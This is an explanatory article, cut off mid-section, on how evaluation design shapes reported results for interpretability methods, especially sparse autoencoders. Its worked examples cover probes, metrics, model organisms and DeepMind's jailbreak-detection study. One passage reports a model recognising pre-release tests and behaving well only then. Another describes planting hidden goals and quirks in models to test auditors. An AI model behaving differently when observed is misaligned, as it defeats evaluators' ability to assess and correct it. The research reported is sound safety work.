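# How evaluation design affects the reported performance of interpretability methods

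## What interpretability methods claim and how they are tested

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what a neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Researchers might use one to claim that a pattern of activity inside a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or that a few components together apply a rule of grammar. To test such claims, researchers have to decide what to measure, what to compare the method with and how to set it up. Poor choices can make a sound method fail the test or a useless one pass.

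Much of the recent debate about testing concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break the activity of a larger network into simpler parts. The reason for using them depends on an idea about how networks store information.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. The vector has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Interpreting the vector one unit, or neuron, at a time often works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues,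 2025) repeats the example of a neuron that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers think that networks usually store a feature as a direction in activation space, not as a single neuron. On this view, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the others.

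*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference between them seldom does harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons too.

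### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list z, whose entries are the latents:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

E is a table of learned weights, b a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

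x̂ = D·z + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over many activations:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, with a weight set by the constant λ. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active at once, because a low L0 means high sparsity. But training works by small adjustments, and a count does not change when a latent shrinks slightly, so the second term instead uses the sum of the latents, known as the L1 penalty. Researchers also control for the length of the dictionary directions, since otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by making its latents small and its directions long.

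The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

Suppose that a network stores three colours in two dimensions, a toy example that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has exactly these three directions in both its encoder and decoder, its offsets are zero and λ is 0.1.

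If green is present at strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). Multiplying it by the three encoder directions gives −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue, and ReLU leaves only the green latent, at 2. The decoder returns 2 × green, which is exactly the original activation, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The loss would be lower if the green latent were slightly too low. At 1.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a total of 0.1975. SAEs with this loss therefore tend to understate how strongly a feature is present.

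Two colours at once cause more trouble. If red is 2 and green is 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder gives 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue, so the green latent doesn't fire even though green is present. If all three colours are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for no colour. This SAE would get a perfect score on a test that compared directions, because all its directions are correct, but it would fail a test that checked whether the green latent fires whenever green is present.

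Many papers call the latents themselves "features". Keeping the two terms separate is useful because whether a latent matches a feature of the network is usually what is in dispute.

### Probes, steering, ablation and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one property from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues analyse a case where two independent features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. The best linear readout explains half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the probability that a feature is present, which is about 95% when p = 5%. A researcher who tried only the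 linear probe would wrongly report that the feature is poorly represented.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding to its activations or fixing some of them at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues took a latent that fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Ablation means removing or replacing an internal component to see what depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues subtracted a latent that fired on apostrophes, and this mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. That is the expected effect, because "s" follows the apostrophe in words like "let's".

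A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known circuit that continues repeated sequences such as A B C A B. One component records at each token which token came before it, and a later component uses these records to find the C that followed the earlier B.

The techniques support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

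1. The activations carry some information about the feature.
2. A readout of a stated kind recovers the feature accurately.
3. The method has found the feature's own direction.
4. The method's reconstruction can replace the original activations without changing what the model does.
5. Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, by the route claimed.
6. The explanation correctly predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it.

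A probe provides evidence about the first two claims, and a successful steering experiment provides evidence for the fifth, but neither settles the third. Many disputes about whether a method "works" arise because people treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

### Why every score is indirect

The toy SAE was easy to check because its three features were known in advance. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans can understand. They loosely settled on a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and conceded that this definition was slightly circular. It also doesn't give researchers a practical way to evaluate an SAE now.

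Researchers therefore score something they can measure and hope it tracks what they want to know. Templeton and colleagues called their training loss only a proxy for interpretability and did not know how to tell whether they had balanced reconstruction and sparsity well. SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, is a collection of such proxies. Researchers can check a method directly on artificial data with planted features, but the result applies to a language model only if the model's activations resemble the artificial ones.

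In an early study, Cunningham and colleagues used an auto-interpretability score to evaluate the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In early layers, SAE latents scored far above several alternatives, including random directions and single neurons, but in the final layer they showed minimal improvement. The score alone cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. SAEs may work less well in the final layer, or late latents may be best explained by their effect on the output, whereas the model writing the descriptions saw only the input text.

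### The four outcomes of a test

A method can work or not, and it can pass a test or fail it, so there are four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical example, researchers propose 100 changes to SAEs, of which 20 are real improvements. Their test passes half of the real improvements and one in five of the other changes.

| | Test finds an improvement | Test finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement (20) | 10 true positives | 10 false negatives |
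| No improvement (80) | 16 false positives | 64 true negatives |

This test is right 74 times in 100, but 16 of the 26 changes it passes are not real improvements, because useless changes far outnumber useful ones. It also rejects half of the real improvements, which are then hard to spot among the failures.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes the consequences of both errors. Researchers improve SAE designs through small comparisons, and later work builds on whichever variant won. If the scores are unreliable, researchers put effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements. False positives are also a risk in safety work, because an auditor who trusts a broken tool may clear a model that deserved a closer look.

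False negatives are probably harder to correct than false positives. People who adopt a bad method keep using it and may notice its faults, but once people abandon a method, they stop producing new evidence in its favour. Negative results do affect where resources go. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025 after its own disappointing results. A stricter pass mark reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so reducing both requires a better test.

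### One method, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows where errors can enter an evaluation. A company wants to know whether an SAE has captured anger in the model behind its customer-service chatbot. Its team has 1,000 test messages, 50 of them angry. The team picks the latent that looks most like anger, flags every message on which it fires, and compares the results with a probe's. The latent flags 80 messages, including 45 of the angry ones. The probe flags 20, all among those 45. The probe therefore scores higher, with 970 correct answers to the latent's 960, but a single change to the test can reverse that result.

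The team might first ask what it wanted to learn from the comparison. Suppose it wanted to know what makes the chatbot apologise, and had only assumed that the cause was anger. By browsing the dictionary, it finds a latent for messages in capital letters, and ablating that latent stops the apologies. A probe trained on anger labels could not have found this. Alternatively, the team could keep its target and change the metric. Accuracy counts a missed complaint and a false alarm as equally bad. If the team cares mainly about missed complaints, the latent is the better choice, because it catches 90% of the angry messages and the probe catches 40%.

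It would also be wise to check whether the test can rank the two detectors. On a new sample of 1,000 messages, the same latent classifies 968 correctly and the same probe 963.

The choice of baseline matters as much. The latent beats the best single neuron, which gets 955 correct, but loses again to the best latent from a dictionary of random directions, which gets 962. Given that loss, the win over the neuron no longer looks like evidence that the SAE learned anything about anger.

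The score also depends on how the method was set up. The dictionary may have split anger into two latents, one for swearing and one for icy politeness, and the team read only one. Reading both gives 976 correct answers. Chance also affects the score. Four more dictionaries, trained in the same way from different random starts, score 973, 974, 972 and 975, all higher than the one the team happened to train first.

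Even with every evaluation choice unchanged, the original result does not reliably show that the probe is more accurate than the latent. The two disagree on 60 messages, of which the probe gets 35 right and the latent 25. If each were equally likely to be right on those messages, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

A team that wanted the SAE to win could have used the same freedom, by choosing the neuron as its baseline or reporting only the dictionary that happened to score best. Readers can detect such choices only if the write-up describes the comparison in enough detail. For example, the summary "SAEs cannot detect anger" omits that the experiment used one latent from one dictionary and that this latent came within a percentage point of a probe. Without those details, nobody would be prompted to try two latents.

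## Choosing what the test stands in for

People have hoped for several different things from SAEs, and a test of one hope can be irrelevant to another. Four hopes come up most often. An SAE might decompose activations completely into its latents. It might isolate human concepts, with one latent for each. It might help with known concepts, for example by detecting toxic messages. And it might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

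Each claim calls for a different proxy target, the measurable thing that a test uses in place of what researchers want to know.

| Claim about the SAE | A proxy target that bears on it | What a poor score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It decomposes activations completely | How much accuracy a probe loses when it reads the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations | Whether the latents it did learn are meaningful |
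| It isolates human concepts | How well single latents match labels that people gave to texts or images | Whether the latents match concepts that the network uses |
| It helps with known concepts | Success at detecting or steering a named concept, compared with other methods | Whether it can find concepts that nobody named |
| It reveals unknown concepts | Success at finding a pattern or behaviour that the investigators don't know in advance | Whether it would find behaviours that arose differently |

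One of these claims can be true of an SAE while another is false. A dictionary that copied the neurons would decompose activations completely, but its latents would be as polysemantic as the neurons. An SAE with large gaps could still help a researcher notice something unexpected.

A proxy can also fail to measure the property it stands in for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored SAEs on photographs of birds and everyday scenes in which people had labelled the concepts. It also took three scores from earlier work and compared their values for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One of these scores, CKNNA, measures whether two representations place the same items close together. It was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that training made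 SAEs less interpretable.

### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

The best-known negative result for SAEs comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an edge. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that contained a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model complied.

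They expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can use every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. If those latents stood for concepts such as danger and violence, the probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns and should work better on new jailbreaks.

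The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made deceptive harmless prompts by placing harmful text inside an innocent task, such as counting its words. The shifted test set used other sources of prompts, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 shifted test examples.

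The dense probe's AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training set. Probes using several latents fitted it well, with most of the improvement coming by five latents, and were nearly perfect on new prompts similar to the training prompts. On the shifted set they did clearly worse than the dense probe, although the team had predicted they would do better. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, but further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

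In a second experiment, the team trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. The losses in AUROC relative to a probe on the original activations were as follows.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

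The information missing from the reconstruction hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered considerably more on unfamiliar ones. A test that used only familiar prompts would not have shown this.

The SAEs helped in one way. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two sources of training data, the team noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before the main comparison, which probably improved the dense probe as well. The project therefore produced a negative result about detecting a known concept and a modest positive result about discovering an unknown one, though Smith and colleagues thought other methods could also have found the giveaways.

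The team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results, which it called disheartening but not sufficient on their own. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on steering, removing knowledge from models and other probing tasks, and the few clear successes seemed to come from niche settings. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had invested too much in them.

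### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, described it on X as a test of the more ambitious hopes for SAEs, namely that they represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose activations completely. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed, arguing that sparse probes on an SAE's latents might not generalise much better than dense probes even if the SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is.

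Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that a concept is present when exactly one of 20 equally common features fires, and absent when none do. "Harmful request" might work like this if fraud, weapons, stalking and 17 other topics each had their own feature. Suppose also that half of the test examples contain the concept, and that a perfect SAE has one latent for each feature.

A probe limited to 5 latents detects the concept only when one of those 5 fires, which happens in 5/20 = 25% of the positive examples. It gets all the negative examples right. Its accuracy is therefore

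½ × 25% + ½ × 100% = 62.5%.

Each further latent adds 2.5 percentage points, so the sparse probe needs all 20 to reach 100%. A dense probe can read the sum of the 20 feature directions. Apart from interference, this sum is high when the concept is present and zero when it is absent, so the dense probe can approach 100%. The sparse probe does much worse even though the dictionary has no faults.

DeepMind's sparse probes failed in a different way, since they did well on familiar prompts, but a small change to the example reproduces that too. Suppose 5 of the 20 features account for 96% of the positive examples in the training set but only 80% of those in the shifted set. A probe on the latents for those 5 features gets 98% on the training set and 90% on the shifted set. A dense probe that saw enough examples of the other 15 features could still approach 100% on both. The sparse-probe results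 are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary was faulty.

A perfect SAE would return the original activations exactly, so a probe on its output would perform as well as a probe on the originals. The losses in the reconstruction results are therefore direct evidence against complete decomposition, and the limit on the number of latents cannot explain them.

Demian Till raised a similar objection to a larger study, which had found no consistent advantage for SAE probes across 113 datasets. Two of its authors discussed it in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, and Till responded by imagining an ideal SAE with no reconstruction error and a latent for every feature. Such an SAE would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes things, but Till saw three reasons why it might still lose:

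- The study read the same layer for every task, and the model might represent the relevant concept simply only at another layer.
- The model might not represent some concepts as a direction at any layer. A dense method could still combine many weakly related features.
- A concept might consist of many features, as in the example above, and a sparse probe can read only a few.

According to a reply to Till, using one layer did favour the ordinary probes somewhat, but probably did not make a big difference. The reply's other concession was that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovery. But its argument was that SAEs are still much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and those are not the concepts people need. Nanda similarly replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap between probes and SAEs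 counts against SAEs whether the dictionary is poor or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

Both sides seem largely right, because they are arguing about different claims. A company that wants to detect harmful prompts should use the dense probe, whichever explanation is correct, but a researcher who wants to know whether the dictionary matches the model's own features learns much less from the comparison. Smith and colleagues themselves became unsure whether even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

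One commenter on their study illustrated the difference with "schmarmful", an invented concept that a model might have and that matches the benchmark's idea of harmful in nearly all cases. An SAE that captured this concept would score lower on DeepMind's test, even though understanding the model requires knowing about it. The commenter proposed predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt.

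The type of shift also matters. DeepMind's dense probe still worked on new jailbreaks, but *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar features when there are more features than dimensions. In the earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions, suppose a probe for red is trained on two examples, red with green and green with blue, with all colours at equal strength. The three possible pairs of colours form an equilateral triangle in activation space. A boundary halfway between the two training examples passes through the third corner, so the probe cannot determine whether red with blue contains red. Researchers who chose this kind of shift might have reported that dense probes fail.

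Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents. An earlier method, SHIFT, did this for a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had come to rely on gender. Researchers inspected the latents and removed those related to gender, without needing the labelled examples separating gender from profession that a dense probe for gender would have required. It later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had looked, and Marks became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cases.

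### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a simple way to reconcile the good and bad results. SAEs had done poorly on tasks where the researcher supplied the concept and the SAE had to detect it, steer towards it or remove it. They had done well on tasks where the goal was to find an unknown concept. "Unknown" means only that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, and the concept can be as ordinary as surprise.

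In one of their examples, researchers started with a large set of news headlines and a measure of how much engagement each received. They trained an SAE on numerical summaries of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and asked a language model to describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

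Another example comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Researchers using a close relative of SAEs found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and further experiments that intervened on the activations confirmed this. To find the plan with a probe, researchers would have had to suspect beforehand that the model was representing "rabbit" at that point.

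Flawed latents do less damage in discovery because they only have to point researchers to a hypothesis. Suppose a latent for protests fires on only half of the headlines about protests. It would miss half of what a detector should find, but it can still draw attention to protests. Researchers can then label all the headlines directly and check whether the relationship holds. This check catches false leads, but if no latent responds to protests, nobody will think to look for a relationship.

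The distinction explains the pattern of results reasonably well, but it has exceptions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge some promising SAE results on known concepts, and accept that researchers who care mainly about steering and detection may see little reason to invest more in SAEs. Success at discovery also doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE latents made faults in datasets easy to spot, but that ordinary probes could eventually reveal the same faults.

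### Choosing a proxy task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends that researchers start from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, and then choose a proxy task on which they can measure progress now. Its criterion for a good proxy is that success on the task would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal.

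The team's main cautionary example was its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it had tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could tell how a slightly smaller error would affect any practical use of SAEs. The team thought it had learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

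This conclusion has exceptions. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that earlier tests mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may have underestimated SAEs in realistic conditions. Google DeepMind accepted that SAEs seemed to detect personal information better in that work, but noted that they were outperformed on English-only data.

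A proxy task can also stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers used steering to reduce this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. That steering test needs checking too, because the steering direction could itself have encouraged bad behaviour, although DeepMind's team doubted this. In the team's simpler example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score well on a poor benchmark but miss strategic deception.

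Critics worry that measurable tasks will displace the original aim of understanding models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers cannot keep separate scores for understanding and performance, because they will end up prioritizing performance. This is a risk when any trick that raises the score counts as success, but the risk is smaller when the task requires understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people.

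Marks also defended practical tasks, but more selectively. In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks argued that an insight gains support when it solves a problem, even a toy one, that nobody could solve without it. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* adds that standard machine learning is usually better for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. By that reasoning, detecting harmful prompts was an unpromising task for SAEs, because researchers could easily collect labelled examples and train a probe on them.

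### Behaviours planted in models

To test whether a method reveals unknown behaviour, researchers need a behaviour that they know about and the investigators don't. They often train one into a model and call the result a model organism. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and teams of investigators tried to discover it, some of them with SAEs. Google DeepMind considers this a good but imperfect proxy for understanding a model. The investigators had access to data that included some of the suspicious training documents, so they could make much of their progress with a clever text search.

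The way in which researchers plant the behaviour can matter even more. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models, based on two small open language models, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used three kinds of training data:

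- pairs of answers, from which the model learns to prefer the one that shows the quirk;
- example conversations that show the quirk;
- documents, such as news articles, that describe or imply it.

They applied each kind to a finished model, alone and mixed with unrelated data, which gave six training methods. For the seventh, they added the pairs of answers to the data for an earlier stage of training, where the pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. This is probably closer to how a model would acquire an unwanted habit by accident.

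A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The rates still differed between quirks. In one set of models that acquired their quirk in the earlier training stage, the submarine quirk appeared in about 81% of relevant answers and the Italian food quirk in about 12%.

Even with this control, the training method made a large difference. One technique for finding quirks, the logit lens, converts activations into the words they seem to make more likely. When applied to the changes that training had made in the last layer of the submarine models, it gave relevant words a combined probability of 0.69 for the model trained only on example conversations and 0.03 for the model that acquired the quirk in the earlier stage. The ranking of training methods also differed between quirks. Adding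 unrelated data, which researchers often do to make the task more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four.

Quirks became even harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues trained "student" models on answers written by models that already had them. Investigations with activation oracles were right 41.1% of the time for the original models and 16.3% for the students, although the students showed the quirks about as often as the originals. One possible reason is that the original models learned from stylistically odd text, which left traces in their activations, while the students learned from a model's ordinary answers.

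A method may therefore fail on one model organism and succeed on another with the same quirk, and its success may come from detecting traces of artificial training. Retraining models on the same data in a different order changed the scores little, but the researchers tried this only with the cake quirk, which was already hard to find. They recommend testing each method on models trained in several ways, including students, with the behaviour equally strong in each.

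They also tried SAEs, but left the results out of their main comparison. They took a ready-made SAE for one of the two base models and ran it on 50 general prompts unrelated to the quirks. For each of 12 quirky models, they selected up to 150 latents whose activity rose most from the base model. A language model then judged whether each latent's description was relevant to the quirk.

Some descriptions will look relevant by chance, so the researchers also scored models for quirks the models did not have, for example by looking for descriptions related to Italian food in the submarine models. They used these scores to estimate a noise floor that irrelevant matches should exceed only about 5% of the time. The floor was about as high as the best real scores. For the submarine quirk, the best model had 6.2% relevant latents against a floor of 5.7%, a difference of about one latent in 150. For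 Italian food, the best model had 7.0% against a floor of 7.5%. Only one model in 12 exceeded its floor, and if the models were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result 46% of the time.

The floor was also imprecise, because each estimate rested on only seven control scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether SAEs can find planted behaviours, especially since it used one dictionary, one layer and existing descriptions of the latents. When the researchers used prompts about military topics instead, all five submarine models scored above the floor. But an investigator would have to already suspect a military quirk to choose those prompts.

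## Choosing the metric

Once researchers have a proxy target, they need a metric, a formula that turns test results into a number. Two metrics that seem to measure the same thing can rank methods in opposite orders.

### Variance explained

The usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations is variance explained. Its complement is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average squared distance between x and x̂) ÷ (average squared distance between x and the mean activation)

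An SAE that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect SAE would have an FVU of 0. An SAE with an FVU of 0.004 explains 99.6% of the variance.

This ratio can be computed in two ways. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that SAEBench and the software library SAELens divided the two distances for each token separately and then averaged the ratios. Suppose the squared distance from the mean is 100 for one token's activation and 1 for another's, and the SAE's squared errors on them are 1 and 0.5. Dividing the average squared error by the average squared distance gives an FVU of 1.5/101, or about 1.5%, while averaging the ratios gives (1% + 50%)/2 = 25.5%. For real SAEs the two versions were roughly proportional, so either can rank them, but Heimersheim got nonsensical results when he mixed the two in one comparison.

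That comparison was with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. After the correction, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M, about as much as basic SAEs, though better SAEs often exceeded 90%. Clustering doesn't assume that activations are sums of features, so a fairly high score for an SAE is only weak evidence that they are.

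### When one direction dominates the score

FVU also gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this can be misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values at a few tokens, which draw the model's attention to those tokens. These values can make the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component (PC1), account for nearly all the variance.

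Let w1 be PC1's share of the variance. The SAE's error has a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up, so

total FVU = w1 × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w1) × (FVU outside PC1).

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. Therefore

FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − w1).

In GPT-2, w1 is about 0.97 and the SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance. The formula gives 0.004/0.03, so about 13% of the variance outside PC1 is unexplained. Delisle and Tan measured 14.1%, which the formula also gives with unrounded inputs. Their results for four of the models follow, all with 64 latents allowed per token.

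| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs had the best total score of the nine models compared and the worst score outside PC1. The two metrics can also disagree about SAEs for the same model. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen's activations before training so that the directions varied more equally, the error outside PC1 fell by 39%, but the total error rose by a factor of 2.4.

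The problem is much smaller in some SAEs from other groups. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the FVU outside PC1 was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU. The difference also depends heavily on which activations the score includes. For Qwen Scope, at the early and middle layers tested, the FVU outside PC1 was 92–220 times the total, but dropping the largest 0.8% of activations reduced this to about 1.03 times. Qwen Scope's developers had also dropped extreme activations during training, so a score on all activations includes inputs the SAEs were not trained for.

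### Important latents that do not recur

Researchers often select latents by ablation damage, the rise in the model's loss when they set one latent to zero. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way in SAEs that differed only in their training seed. They counted a latent as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

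In five of the ten models, the 50 latents that mattered most to the model were less likely than random latents to have a match in another dictionary. On average, 43.5–48 of them had no match, compared with an expected 19–27 of 50 latents picked at random.

This happens because an SAE can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. Suppose the PC1 part of an activation is 10v, where v is a unit vector. A single latent pointing along v could supply it. So could two latents with directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both latents have activation 10, their u parts cancel and the sum is 10v. Most of the SAEs in the study were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents for each token and don't penalize their size, so both solutions have the same loss. Another training run may produce latents with a different u, which won't match the first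 pair.

Ablation also makes each member of the pair look very important. Setting one to zero removes half of the PC1 part and leaves 8.7 units of u uncancelled. The resulting error is as large as the whole PC1 part.

Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active latents. Two experiments support the explanation:

- In four models, removing only the part of a top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1 caused 88–100% of the damage, as one would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation.
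- Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. In the example above, the pair has a total activity of 20 and the single latent only 10, so the penalty favours the single latent.

The second result doesn't fit the simple example perfectly. After the change, most of the top 50 latents still pointed partly along PC1, but they were now largely the same latents in every run.

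To correct the problem, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, recurrence among the top 50 latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, dropping from the ranking any latents that point partly along PC1 worked about as well. Neither correction removes the general instability across training seeds, since only about half of all latents recurred with or without PC1.

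A bad ranking can also make a dictionary look useless for steering. To test control of verb agreement, Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse. They counted a success if this made the model switch between "is" and "are", but copying from a sentence that differed only in a noun that wasn't the subject did not. In Pythia-1.4B, the original ranking gave no successes. When they left out the latents aligned with PC1, the success rate was 31.9% with the same dictionary.

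The type of ablation mattered too. In GPT-2, replacing a latent's value at every token with a random value from elsewhere in the data gave 4% recurrence among the top 50, while replacing it only where the latent already fired gave 83%. The second method gave only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so a gentler ablation does not reliably avoid the problem.

### Loss recovered

FVU weights errors of equal size equally, whatever their effect on the model. Researchers can measure that effect by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recording the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token). In Delisle and Tan's experiments, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations raised the model's loss by 0.115, while one that explained only 93.3% in Gemma-2-9B raised the loss by 0.080.

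Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with ablation − original loss)

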